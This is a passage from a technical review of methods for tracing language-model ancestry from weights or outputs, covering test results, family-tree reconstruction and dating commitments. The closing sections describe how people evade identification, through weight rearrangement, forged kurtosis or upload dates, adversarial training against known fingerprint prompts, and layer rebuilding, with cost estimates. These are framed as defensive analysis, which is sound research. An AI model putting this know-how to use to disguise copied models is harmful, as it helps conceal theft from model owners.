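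They report each derivative's result as a number of standard deviations from the average independent pair. A derivative whose weights have hardly changed lies 355 standard deviations away and has a score of 1, so the other results convert to scores between 0 and 1. The table gives the lowest score in each group and the detection rates of HuRef and REEF at a false positive rate of 1%. With only 90 pairs, that rate allows no false positives.

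| Modification | Lowest AWM score | Detected by HuRef | Detected by REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 100% | 60% |
| Adding images, video or audio | 0.82 | 100% | 0% |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.42 | 90% | 0% |
| Continued training | 0.38 | 50% | 20% |
| Pruning, mostly with retraining | 0.04 | 80% | 0% |

The highest AWM score of an independent pair was 0.015, so AWM classified all 150 pairs correctly.

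### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Low-rank adapters and instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) hardly affect most fingerprints. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on 58 models from the benchmark LeaFBench. For both kinds of modification, HuRef, the standard-deviation profile and their own method had an AUC of 1, and REEF had at least 0.994. The fifth method, a gradient-based fingerprint, did worse, with an AUC of 0.72 for adapters and 0.86 for instruction tuning.

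In reinforcement learning, a developer rates a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. All ten models trained this way in the AWM test scored above 0.999, so this training changed their weights even less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Zeng and colleagues appear to have mislabelled one entry, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights listed as a derivative of one with 7 billion. Two models of such different shapes would be very unlikely to score almost 1, so they probably compared it with a closer relative.

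### Continued training

The ten models in this group trained on a further 500 billion to 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code or mathematics. The table shows seven of them, with HuRef scores converted the same way.

| Derivative | Further tokens | AWM score | HuRef score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 500 billion | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 500 billion | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 520 billion | 0.71 | 0.23 |
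| CodeLlama-70B-Python | 620 billion | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 700 billion | 0.52 | 0.05 or less |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 trillion | 0.50 | 0.03 or less |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion | 0.38 | 0.04 or less |

The number of training tokens only roughly predicts how much a fingerprint weakens. Training on 500 billion tokens left one Gemma model at 0.76 and the other at 0.56, and Qwen2.5-Coder lost only a little more than Qwen2.5-Math although it trained on 5.5 times as much text. The learning rate probably matters too.

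HuRef gave independent models scores of up to 0.12, so it missed the last four models in the table. Its table for queries and keys, E W_qᵀW_k Eᵀ, multiplies four matrices, which helps to explain the low scores. If training leaves each matrix with a cosine of c to its original, and the changes are unrelated to the old weights, the cosine of the product is about c⁴. AWM's tables contain the query or key matrix only twice, so its score falls to about c². With c = 0.6, HuRef would score 0.13, barely above its highest score for independent models, and AWM would score 0.36, which is 24 times its highest score for independent models.

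### Conversion to a mixture of experts

To convert a conventional model into a mixture of experts, a developer can either copy its feed-forward part into every expert or divide that part's hidden units among them. The developer then adds a router, a small new matrix that selects the experts for each token, and continues training. The conversion leaves the embeddings and attention matrices unchanged, and AWM uses only the embeddings, queries and keys. A freshly converted model would therefore score 1, so the lower scores in the test must come from the training that followed.

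Six of the ten converted models are versions of LLaMA-MoE, all made from Llama-2-7B, which limits the variety of the set. These six score between 0.92 and 0.94. A fine-tuned version of Mixtral scores 0.67 against Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE scores 0.49 against Qwen-1.8B, and MiniCPM-MoE scores 0.42 against MiniCPM-2B. REEF's AUC was 0.508, about the same as guessing.

AWM shows that such a model inherited its attention matrices but gives no information about the experts. An examiner could trace the experts' origin by matching their hidden units to the reference model's, as Zhu and colleagues did for pruned models. If a developer divided the 11,008 units of a Llama-2-7B block among 16 experts, each expert would have 688 units, all of which should have counterparts in the original block.

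### Traces of the random starting weights

All the fingerprints in these tests measure weights or activations that training has shaped. Tong and colleagues instead look for a trace of the random numbers used to initialise the weight matrices before training.

An untrained model can favour one token, even though one would expect it to pick the next token more or less evenly from its vocabulary. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences of 1,024 tokens to an untrained GPT-2-type model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It chose the same next token for 10.2% of the sequences. With a different seed, and therefore different random weights, it favoured a different token.

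They trace this to two parts of the architecture. The non-linear function in the feed-forward part mostly lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones, so its average output is not zero, and this pushes the vectors of all texts in a common direction. Attention then averages over the tokens of a text. For example, the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3) is (1, 0), which keeps what the two vectors share and cancels the difference. The random weights determine the common direction, and tokens whose rows in the output matrix happen to point that way get high scores whatever the text is.

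The preference is much weaker in models of the Llama type. The most frequent token came up 6 to 9 times in 10,000 sequences, compared with the four or five times expected by chance. Tong and colleagues also report that about 20% of the tokens accounted for 80% of an untrained Llama-type model's 10,000 choices. This proves little, because purely random choices would give about 21%. Those 8,000 choices can include at most 8,000 different tokens, which is 25% of Llama 2's vocabulary. The case for SeedPrints therefore depends on its statistical test.

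For that test, the examiner feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token vectors. For each model, the examiner then lists the coordinates of the final vector that have the lowest averages. (The test also works with the scores of tokens.) For every coordinate on both lists, the examiner ranks the inputs by how high that coordinate is relative to the others on the list, and compares the two models' rankings by Kendall's tau:

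τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If the reference model ranks four inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the suspect model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The last step tests whether τ is higher on average than it is for random numbers. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of common descent.

In one Llama-type model, the correlation (τ) between token preferences before and after training was only about 0.006. With 10,000 inputs, τ for a single coordinate varies by about 0.0067 by chance, so one coordinate isn't enough to distinguish the signal from noise. The average of 100 independent coordinates would vary by only 0.0007, which makes the same correlation easy to detect.

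But the coordinates of one model are not independent, and the comparison with random numbers does not account for any similarity between models of the same architecture. The p-values could therefore be too low. Tong and colleagues compared eight trained models with the starting weights of a different seed. One version of the test gave p-values below 0.05 for three of these unrelated pairs, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. None fell below 0.01, but eight pairs are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1%.

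The test linked each of the eight trained models to its own starting weights. All eight were small, with 12 layers in the Llama-type ones, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The experiments don't test what happens if someone reorders the shared coordinates. Because the test uses random inputs, the same vector would then be a different input for the modified model, so the examiner would have to restore the order first.

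### Ancestry or training data?

Tong and colleagues then tested whether fingerprints depend on a model's ancestry or its training data. They continued training a small Llama-type model, first trained on web text, separately on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on The Stack, a collection of program code. They did the same with an unrelated model that started from another seed. Each row of the table compares one of the four resulting models with the first model.

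| Model examined | Standard-deviation profile | REEF | Plain cosine | HuRef | SeedPrints p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant, stories | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| Unrelated, stories | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Descendant, code | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| Unrelated, code | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

Tong and colleagues counted a score above 0.8 as a match. By that rule, all four earlier methods missed the descendant trained on code, and the standard-deviation profile wrongly matched the unrelated model trained on stories. Tong and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods' scores largely reflect how similar the models' training data is.

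The table supports this conclusion for the profile and REEF, which both gave the unrelated model trained on stories a higher score than the true descendant trained on code. But the plain cosine and HuRef ranked both descendants above both unrelated models. They failed only because of the threshold of 0.8, which comes from the work on REEF and has no justification for other measures. A threshold of 0.45 for the cosine or 0.07 for HuRef would have classified all four models correctly.

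The experiment also covered models of the Qwen type. The weights of the descendant trained on code moved far less than in the Llama type, with a cosine of 0.995 compared with 0.585. All four methods ranked the descendants above the unrelated models, but REEF still missed the descendant trained on code at the threshold of 0.8, and the profile wrongly matched both unrelated models.

These findings seem to contradict the papers that introduced the earlier methods, which describe them as robust to further training. For the methods that compare weights directly, the choice of threshold explains most of the conflict. Scale may explain some of it, since a small model that has seen only 10 billion tokens could change more under new data than a large one that has seen trillions. But even among the largest models, HuRef could not tell the Qwen derivatives trained on 700 billion tokens or more from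 independent models at any reasonable threshold.

REEF's dependence on data also appears in large models. Zeng and colleagues measured a REEF similarity of 0.948 between two independent models, LLaMA-2-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. OpenLLaMA's developers trained it on an open reconstruction of the first LLaMA's dataset, so similar training data could explain the high score. REEF's developers had found a low similarity for the same two models, which suggests that the score depends heavily on the choice of texts or layers.

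### How much training erases a match?

Qwen2.5-Coder had 5.5 trillion tokens of continued training, the most known to leave a clear match. Its AWM score of 0.38 is 25 times that of the closest independent pair. There is less evidence that SeedPrints works at this scale. Among derivatives of Llama-2-7B, its p-values were below 10⁻⁹⁵ for two models trained on a further 0.4 and 1.8 billion tokens. They rose to 0.0005 for Meditron (48 billion) and 0.002 for CodeLlama (500 billion), which is not far from the limit of 0.01. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in the International Conference on Learning Representations version of their paper that SeedPrints also withstands prolonged training. They add that tests on fine-tuned models, where detection is much easier, may have created "a false sense of safety".

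No published experiment appears to have continued a derivative's training until AWM or the matching test of Zhu and colleagues failed to identify it. The closest case is Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from an 8-billion-weight model and then trained on that model's token scores. Its AWM score is 0.038, about 2.5 times the highest score for an independent pair. This margin is uncertain because the models in each independent pair are similar in size, and a pair with 1 and 8 billion weights might score differently. The matching test found no counterpart for three of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 blocks, so a match can disappear from part of a model.

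In principle, training can erase a match completely. Most training algorithms shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of a weight. After 100,000 steps, only 5% would remain of anything that the training did not renew. Qwen2.5-Coder's 5.5 trillion training tokens would take more than a million steps at 4 million tokens per step. Since the model still resembles its parent, its training must have kept renewing much of what it inherited, presumably because the model still uses it. The random patterns that SeedPrints uses have no such function in the model and may fade sooner, although Tong and colleagues found that the correlation levelled off in their small models.

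### Distillation

A student that starts from its own random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, which do not depend on the order of the teacher's units. Shuffling the 11,008 units within each block of the teacher would leave its outputs unchanged and produce the same student. The student's weights therefore contain no information about that order, and even a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would have similar units in the same positions only by chance.

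The permutation test of Zhu and colleagues relies only on that order, so it remains valid even though the student's weights depend on the teacher's. A low p-value is no more likely for a teacher and its student than for any other independent pair.

Models trained from separate random starts are also unlikely to end up with the same weights. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small disturbances at the beginning of training make otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity falls rapidly as training goes on, which may also help explain why a derivative, which starts from trained weights, stays close to its parent.

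The student's outputs can still contain traces of the teacher. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to tell three collections of web text apart. The classifier could also identify a language model's training collection from the model's output, even for a 7-billion-weight model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. If a teacher generated the training text, the student should reproduce the teacher's patterns in the same way.

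Such traces identify the source of the text, which may not be a teacher that the developer queried. The student also remains distinguishable from the teacher. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models apart by their text even when the models had trained on exactly the same data. Different random seeds were enough to make the models' text distinguishable.

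If a student starts from an existing model's weights, as many published "distilled" models do, comparing weights will match it to that model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned from DeepSeek-R1 but started from Qwen2.5-14B, so its weights match Qwen's. It is one of the distilled models in the LeaFBench test, where HuRef, the standard-deviation profile and SeedPrints all had an AUC of 1 for distillation. The methods recognised the model each student started from, not its teacher. A weight comparison identifies the teacher only if the student started from the teacher's weights, as Llama-3.2-1B did.

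## Can one tell which model descends from which?

Comparing weights can link a distilled student to the model it started from, but it treats the two models alike. Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and CKA all give the same result if the examiner swaps the models, so none of them can show which came first. If X and Y are related and the examiner has only their score, there are three possible family graphs:

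- X → Y (someone made Y by modifying X)
- Y → X (someone made X by modifying Y)
- X ← Z → Y (both come from a third model, Z)

The cosine similarity between two models' weights doesn't show whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third model, Z. A fine-tuning change of relative size r gives parent and child a cosine of 1/√(1 + r²), and two siblings with separate, unrelated changes of that size have a cosine of 1/(1 + r²). For r = 0.1, these are 0.995 and 0.990, but a parent and child would also score 0.990 if the change were 14%. The examiner may also be unable to look for Z, because its developer may have deleted it or never published it.

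### Rebuilding a family tree from distances

With more than two models, an examiner can measure the distance between every pair and look for the minimum spanning tree, the network that connects all the models with the smallest total length. This works if each modification moves a model further from its ancestors. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports that, in a family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them in the tree.

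Take four models with these invented distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6.4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6.4 | 0 |

The shortest link is A–B. Adding A–C and B–D connects all four models with a total length of 11, and no other network is as short. The links don't yet show which model descends from which. Any of the four could be the original model, or root, and the choice of root determines the direction of every link. If A is the root, B and C are its children and D is its grandchild. If D is the root, the order is D → B → A → C.

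### Weight outliers as a cue for direction

To find the root, Horwitz and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that changes steadily during training. They chose kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie far from the average μ:

k = mean of (w − μ)⁴ / (mean of (w − μ)²)²

Four weights of 1 and four of −1 have a kurtosis of 1. If six of the eight are 0 and the others are 2 and −2, the variance is the same but the kurtosis is 4. In their experiments, kurtosis rose while a model was trained on broad data and fell while it was fine-tuned for a narrow task. They suggest, only as an intuition, that broad data require more varied weights.

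The MoTHer method adds a penalty to every arrow that leads from a model with lower kurtosis to one with higher kurtosis, then searches for the directed tree with the lowest total. Suppose the kurtosis is 3.9 for A, 3.7 for B, 3.6 for C and 3.5 for D, and the penalty is 1. With A as the root, no arrow is penalised and the total is 11. Making B or C the root reverses one arrow and raises the total to 12, and making D the root reverses two and raises it to 13, so the method chooses A as the root.

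Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on image-recognition models that they had fine-tuned themselves, in groups of 105 models from five families. They counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 94% for ordinary fine-tuning and 96–100% for low-rank adapters. It was 79% in a single family of 121 models over five generations.

The examiner must first know whether each model's training was broad or narrow, because the rule for kurtosis is reversed for narrow training. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Horwitz and colleagues assumed the training was broad and recovered every link but one. The opposite assumption would have favoured the opposite direction of descent. For a language model given long further training on program code, it isn't obvious which assumption is right.

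### Singular values for families, singular vectors for close relatives

A method from August 2026 uses one measure to recognise model families and another to compare close relatives. For the first, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compute the "spectral energy" of each matrix from its singular values σᵢ:

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

They correlate the resulting curves across the layers of two models and average the results over seven kinds of matrix to get a score called Trace. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared weights, so the spectral energy is the size ‖W‖ of the matrix. When the weights average close to zero, this is proportional to their standard deviation. Trace is therefore nearly the same as the standard-deviation profile of Yoon and colleagues, extended from the attention matrices to the feed-forward ones.

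The test set has 57 pairs of public models. In 27 pairs the models come from different developers, in 10 they are different sizes from the same series, and in 20 one is a base model and the other is a version of it with further training. Chen and colleagues doubled this to over 110 pairs by adding slight noise to the weights, but the noisy copies provide little new evidence.

The reported results are AUCs, not accuracy at a fixed threshold. Trace, AWM and the standard-deviation profile all separated derivatives from same-series pairs perfectly. For separating same-series pairs from independent ones, the reported AUCs are 0.850 for Trace, 0.655 for the profile and 0.256 for AWM. However, the scores listed for the 37 original pairs give AUCs of about 0.96 for Trace, 0.67 for the profile and 0.72 for AWM. Trace is best in both sets of figures, but in the second AWM does better than chance. Models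 of different sizes in one series usually start from separate random weights, so this part of the test measures whether Trace can recognise a developer's methods, not descent.

For close relatives, Chen and colleagues compare the directions each matrix stretches most. They take the 256 leading singular vectors of a matrix in each model and calculate the cosines of the angles between the subspaces these vectors span. If each subspace had only one direction, (1, 0) in one model and (0.8, 0.6) in the other, the cosine would be 0.8. The score averages the three lowest cosines in each of the three worst-matching layers, so it is sensitive to small rotations.

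A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 5,200 instructions scored 0.976 against the original. With 52,000 instructions the score fell to 0.889, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.814. All other measures in the comparison stayed above 0.99. But rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, with no training at all, lowered the score to 0.357, so a low score does not always mean that many training steps separate a model from the original. Both measures are also symmetric, so they cannot show which of two models descends from the other.

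### Trees from outputs alone

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) builds trees of models without access to their weights. Each model completes 128 short openings from mathematical texts or program code, 32 times per opening. The method calculates a similarity S between 0 and 1 from how often two models produce the same first four characters, and uses −log S as the distance between them. Neighbour joining, an algorithm from biology, then arranges the models in a tree.

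Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees mostly grouped them into their known families. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models ended up close together even though different organisations had trained them. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, so models can appear close together on a tree because they share training data rather than weights.

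Neighbour joining assumes that common ancestors are extinct, as they usually are in biology, so it places every model at the tip of a branch, including Mistral-7B, whose descendants are in the same tree. It also produces a tree without a root. For five Mistral derivatives that had no descendants in the test, it recovered the correct tree from mathematical prompts. With code prompts, it found the right branches but put the root in the wrong place.

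### What maps of public models have found

Examiners would need to infer descent less often if uploaders declared where their models came from. When Horwitz and colleagues examined over 800,000 models on Hugging Face in 2024, about 60% had no description or one without useful information about the model's origin. From a manual check of 500 descriptions, they estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models had their direct parent listed, and many had only the original base model listed.

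Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues later mapped models in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) and found that fewer than 30% specified a parent. Of 33,870 models that others named as their source, 1,612 were no longer on the site. The deletion of one version of Stable Diffusion broke 3,038 references.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the families among 1.86 million models using declared parents. One family, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent had more similar metadata, on average, than a parent and its child, so an examiner who guessed a missing parent by picking the model with the most similar metadata could easily pick a sibling. Child models tended to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms.

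These maps use uploaders' declarations without checking them against the weights, so they can be used to count missing declarations but not false ones. Cases like Llama3-V show that developers sometimes conceal a parent model, but they don't show how often a declared parent is wrong.

Horwitz and colleagues also tested how well weights can fill gaps in the 2025 map. They applied MoTHer and a new method to three real model families.

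| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the most common parent | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| New method | 79% | 80% | 85% |

MoTHer did much worse here than on its own test set, and for the Llama family it was less accurate than always guessing the most common parent. The new method relies on patterns in how people upload models. For example, 99.41% of quantized models have no documented children, so the method never identifies a quantized model as a parent. Without this rule, its accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. The method also allows for the possibility that models fine-tuned from the same parent with slightly different settings are closer to one another than to the parent.

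The method uses upload dates to determine which model descends from which. In more than 400,000 documented relationships, the parent was uploaded before the child 99.73% of the time. However, these relationships come from uploaders who named a parent, and the figure may be lower for those who want to hide a model's origin.

### Models with several parents

A merged model has several parents, but a spanning tree allows each model only one. An unrecognised merge can also remove correct links between models that are not merges. The four models in the earlier example can be given coordinates that match their distances: A = (0, 0, 0), B = (3, 0, 0), C = (0, 4, 0) and D = (3, 0, 4). An equal merge of B and C is E = (1.5, 2, 0), which is 2.5 away from each of A, B and C. The shortest spanning tree now connects all three to E and drops the correct links A–B and A–C.

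The 2025 method avoids some of this by adding models in order of upload, so E can't become the parent of an older model. It takes a merged model's parents from its description, which popular merging programs often fill in automatically, rather than inferring them from the weights.

If the examiner has all the parents, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can recover their shares by subtracting the common ancestor, here A:

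E − A = 0.5(B − A) + 0.5(C − A)

This equation also contains a hint about the direction of descent. Making B from E and C would require shares of 2 and −1, and ordinary averaging never produces a negative share.

Cosine similarity can identify the parents of a merged model but does not reliably show how much each contributed. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues averaged three unrelated image models in pairs, with equal shares, and fine-tuned each result five times. The cosines identified both parents every time, but the merge of the ImageNet and DINO models had a cosine of 0.976 with ImageNet and 0.192 with DINO. If two unrelated parents have weights of size a and b, their equal average has cosines of a/√(a² + b²) and b/√(a² + b²) with them. The measured values therefore fit equal shares if ImageNet's weights are about five times as large as DINO's. An examiner who has both parents can check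 this.

When a model's parents are closely related, subspace scores differ too little to show which model descends from which. Chen and colleagues merged two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the merged model had subspace scores of 0.978 and 0.972 with its parents and 0.965 with their common base.

### Making a model look older

Suppose the maker of B claims that A came from B. Kurtosis is weak evidence against this claim because it changes under the output-preserving rescaling of U and D. If the weights in each matrix followed a single bell curve, doubling half the rows of U and halving the matching columns of D would raise the kurtosis of both from 3 to 4.08. In the four-model example, if B's kurtosis rose above A's and the distances stayed the same, MoTHer would make B the root.

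Rescaling would also increase B's distance from the other models, but an examiner could reverse it by first giving every unit a standard length. A forger could instead train the model a little further in a way that rewards outliers, which would be harder to undo.

Upload dates are harder to fake if the host records them, but they show only when a file appeared on the site. The maker of B can claim to have kept it private for a year before uploading it. The conclusion that Pangu Pro MoE took weights from Qwen2.5-14B, and not the reverse, depends on release dates, so it has the same weakness. According to Laufer and colleagues, every model uploaded to Hugging Face before 2 March 2022 carries that date, because the site did not track upload times before then.

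A claim about which model descends from which is easiest to defend when the modification destroyed information. If B is a 4-bit copy of A, each weight in A rounds to the corresponding value in B. For A to have come from B instead, further training would have had to change almost every weight without moving any far enough to round differently. Altering B's kurtosis or upload date does not remove this evidence, though further training of B would gradually blur it. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no such evidence. For example, anyone who has a low-rank adapter can undo its changes by subtracting them from the weights.

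Developers could strengthen their position with dated commitments. A developer computes the SHA-256 digest of the finished weights and either publishes it or has an independent service record the date, neither of which reveals the weights. In a dispute, the developer produces the file and anyone can check that it matches the digest. A hash's sensitivity to small changes is useful here, because nobody can alter a model today and make it match a digest published last year.

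A commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not who trained it or that the other model didn't exist earlier. A thief who obtained A before its developer made any commitment could commit to a copy first. Developers can reduce this risk by also committing to the random starting weights and to checkpoints throughout training. Someone who stole only the finished model would not have these, and an examiner could rerun a short stretch of training to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next. For a model already in circulation, a new commitment to the finished weights proves only that they exist now, so its developer would need older records to show that it came first.

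## What does it cost to evade identification?

Dated commitments require almost nothing of an honest developer. Someone who modifies a model and wants to hide its origin has to use computing time, give up some of the model's capability, or both. How much depends on which test the examiner uses.

To compare the costs of identification and evasion, suppose that a data-centre graphics processor rents for $3 an hour. Real prices vary with the card and the contract, and every total below scales with this rate. AWM compares two models in less than 30 seconds, for under three cents. The attention fingerprint described in *AttnDiff* takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-weight model, or 25 cents. LLMPrint, the prompt-based method of Hu and colleagues, takes 28 minutes if a service returns only text, which costs $1.40 plus whatever the service charges for 30,000 short requests. Building its 300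 prompts takes 60 hours, or $180, but the owner does this only once for each reference model.

### Rearranging or damaging the weights

The easiest disguise is to rearrange the weights without changing the outputs. For a 7-billion-weight model, an ordinary computer can rewrite the 15 GB file in minutes. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, rearranging the weights changed the models' outputs by at most 0.0001 but reduced the plain cosine similarity between the weights by 97%. This defeats tests that compare weights position by position, but methods based on invariants, such as GhostSpec and SELF, can still recognise the copy.

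Someone can also copy a model's layers into a model of a different depth, which Liu and colleagues call weight repackaging. Their examples are Solar-10.7B, made by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48, and Mistral-11B, a similar expansion by a member of the public. They argue that most fingerprinting methods cannot handle this because they assume both models have the same structure. But GhostSpec aligns models of different depths, and Zhu and colleagues' robust matching test can compare any block with any other. Copying layers takes almost no computing, although the enlarged model usually needs further training to work well.

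Merging a model with others also takes little effort. LLMPrint recognised 64 of 70 public merges that included Llama-3-8B. It missed the other six, although apparently nobody had tried to hide them.

Adding random noise to the weights ruins a model long before it hides the model's origin. The noise would have to be about six times as large as the weights to lower the cosine similarity to 0.16, the score of one pair of independent models. Rounding the weights to 2 bits adds noise only about 36% as large as the weights, and even that often makes retraining necessary. Heavy pruning also ruins a model before it hides the model's origin.

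### Training against a known test

An adversary who knows how a test works can train a copy to respond differently to it. *AttnDiff* reports such an attack on two related Gemma-2 models. The adversary knew the method and between 12 and 48 of the owner's 60 prompt pairs, and trained a low-rank adapter for 96 steps to weaken the attention shifts that the method measures. The table shows the altered model's similarity to the reference model after the attack, compared with 0.992 before it.

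| Pairs known to the adversary | Score on known pairs | Score on the owner's other pairs | Score on 60 new pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 22.0 |
| 24 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 | 22.3 |
| 36 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 23.1 |
| 48 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 23.7 |

The attack had almost no effect on new pairs. Even on known pairs, only one score fell below 0.90, the threshold at which the method had no false positives. That score comes from only 12 pairs. Oddly, the adversary did best with the least information. This may be because the number of training steps was fixed, so each pair in a larger set received less training.

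Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The original model scored 27.7, and ordinary fine-tuning of the same length lowered this to between 19.7 and 19.9. The attacked models lost some of the benefit of fine-tuning but still predicted text better than the original. The attack failed because its effect did not carry over to new prompts, not because it damaged the model.

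The attack was also weak. The training shrank the attention shifts, but CKA ignores overall size, so shrinking every shift by the same factor would not have changed the score. According to the paper itself, the attack did not target the score directly, and one pair of models and 96 steps do not establish resistance to unrestricted attacks.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint against three adversaries, using derivatives of Llama-3-8B that the method had originally recognised.

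| What the adversary knew | Derivatives still detected |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the instruction that opens every prompt | 16.7% |
| Only the general method | 96.7% |

In the second and third cases, the adversary had to build 300 prompts of their own and train against them. If each prompt costs them what it costs the owner, that is about $180, plus a short fine-tuning run. Hu and colleagues consider the second adversary better informed than a real one would be, but their paper prints the instruction and the settings, and the code is public. An owner who uses LLMPrint exactly as published should therefore expect a result closer to 16.7% than to 96.7%. Writing a different instruction is free and may restore much of the protection. However, the third adversary made only one guess at the wording, and a more thorough adversary might do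 better.

The published results for these attacks give detection rates but not the effect on the models' abilities. Some derivatives escaped LLMPrint by accident when the examiner had token probabilities. Among these, the derivatives of Llama-3-8B scored 14 percentage points below their parent on MMLU, while those of the small DeepSeek model lost an average of only about 5 points on the worst of three benchmarks. Deliberate training to evade identification could well reduce a model's abilities even less, because it has to change only the model's answers to a few hundred unusual prompts.

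Output tests generally perform poorly against adversaries. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) made at least 94% of fingerprint queries fail for nine of ten output-based schemes, with little loss of utility. Most of these schemes used planted marks.

An operator can also refuse to answer prompts that look unnatural. A filter set to reject one in 1,000 ordinary exam questions blocked 19% of LLMPrint's prompts but reduced detection only slightly. For Llama-3-8B derivatives with further training, the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 94.4% when the test used token probabilities, and from 94.4% to 92.2% when it used only text. A stricter filter would block more of LLMPrint's prompts, but it would also reject more of customers' ordinary prompts.

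### Rebuilding layers

A modifier can discard some inherited weights instead of adjusting them. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a derivative of Llama 2-7B. They replaced the feed-forward part of one block with a new one that had random weights and twice as many hidden units. They then trained the new part to reproduce the old part's outputs for 10,000 steps, by which point it had stopped improving. They repeated this for each of the 32 blocks, leaving the rest of the model unchanged each time.

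The robust matching test still linked every rebuilt part to the corresponding part of Llama 2-7B. For the first block, the result was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. None of the rebuilt parts' weights came from Llama 2, so the test must have responded to what the parts compute, as it did with GPT-2.

Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment to look for disguises that nobody has thought of, because they cannot list every change to the weights that preserves the outputs. They conjecture that if some such change could fool the test, training from random weights would be as likely to produce it as to produce something close to the original. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training does not produce a disguise by chance. It is weaker evidence about a modifier who searches for one deliberately, and Zhu and colleagues call their simulated adversary only "somewhat strong".

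Computing time would not prevent someone from rebuilding more of the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each input vector, and a modern data-centre card can perform around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The new part has about 270 million weights. Assuming 5,000 vectors per step, the 10,000 steps would take about three and a half minutes. Doing this for all 32 blocks would take less than two hours and cost under $6.

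Quality is the more likely obstacle. Each rebuilt part is slightly wrong, and the errors would accumulate over 32 blocks. The parts were also trained on random vectors, which differ from the vectors real text produces. The experiment replaced only one part at a time, so it does not show how well a fully rebuilt model would work or whether the test would still recognise it. The modifier would also have to alter the embeddings and attention matrices, which other methods compare.

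### Continued training and distillation

The same rule gives the price of continued training. For a model with 7 billion weights and 750 billion tokens, the amount that Zhu and colleagues give for Llemma, the calculation is

7 × 10⁹ × 750 × 10⁹ × 6 ≈ 3.2 × 10²² operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, this training takes about 22,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 512 GPUs would finish in 43 hours, and at $3 per GPU-hour it would cost about $66,000. Llemma could still be matched to Llama 2 after training on this scale.

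The table applies the calculation to other runs, treating each model as having exactly 7 billion weights.

| Training run | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training on Llemma's scale | 750 billion | 22,000 | $66,000 |
| A new model on Llama 2's scale | 2 trillion | 58,000 | $175,000 |
| Distillation into a new model | 2 trillion | 78,000 | $233,000 |
| Continued training on Qwen2.5-Coder's scale | 5.5 trillion | 160,000 | $481,000 |

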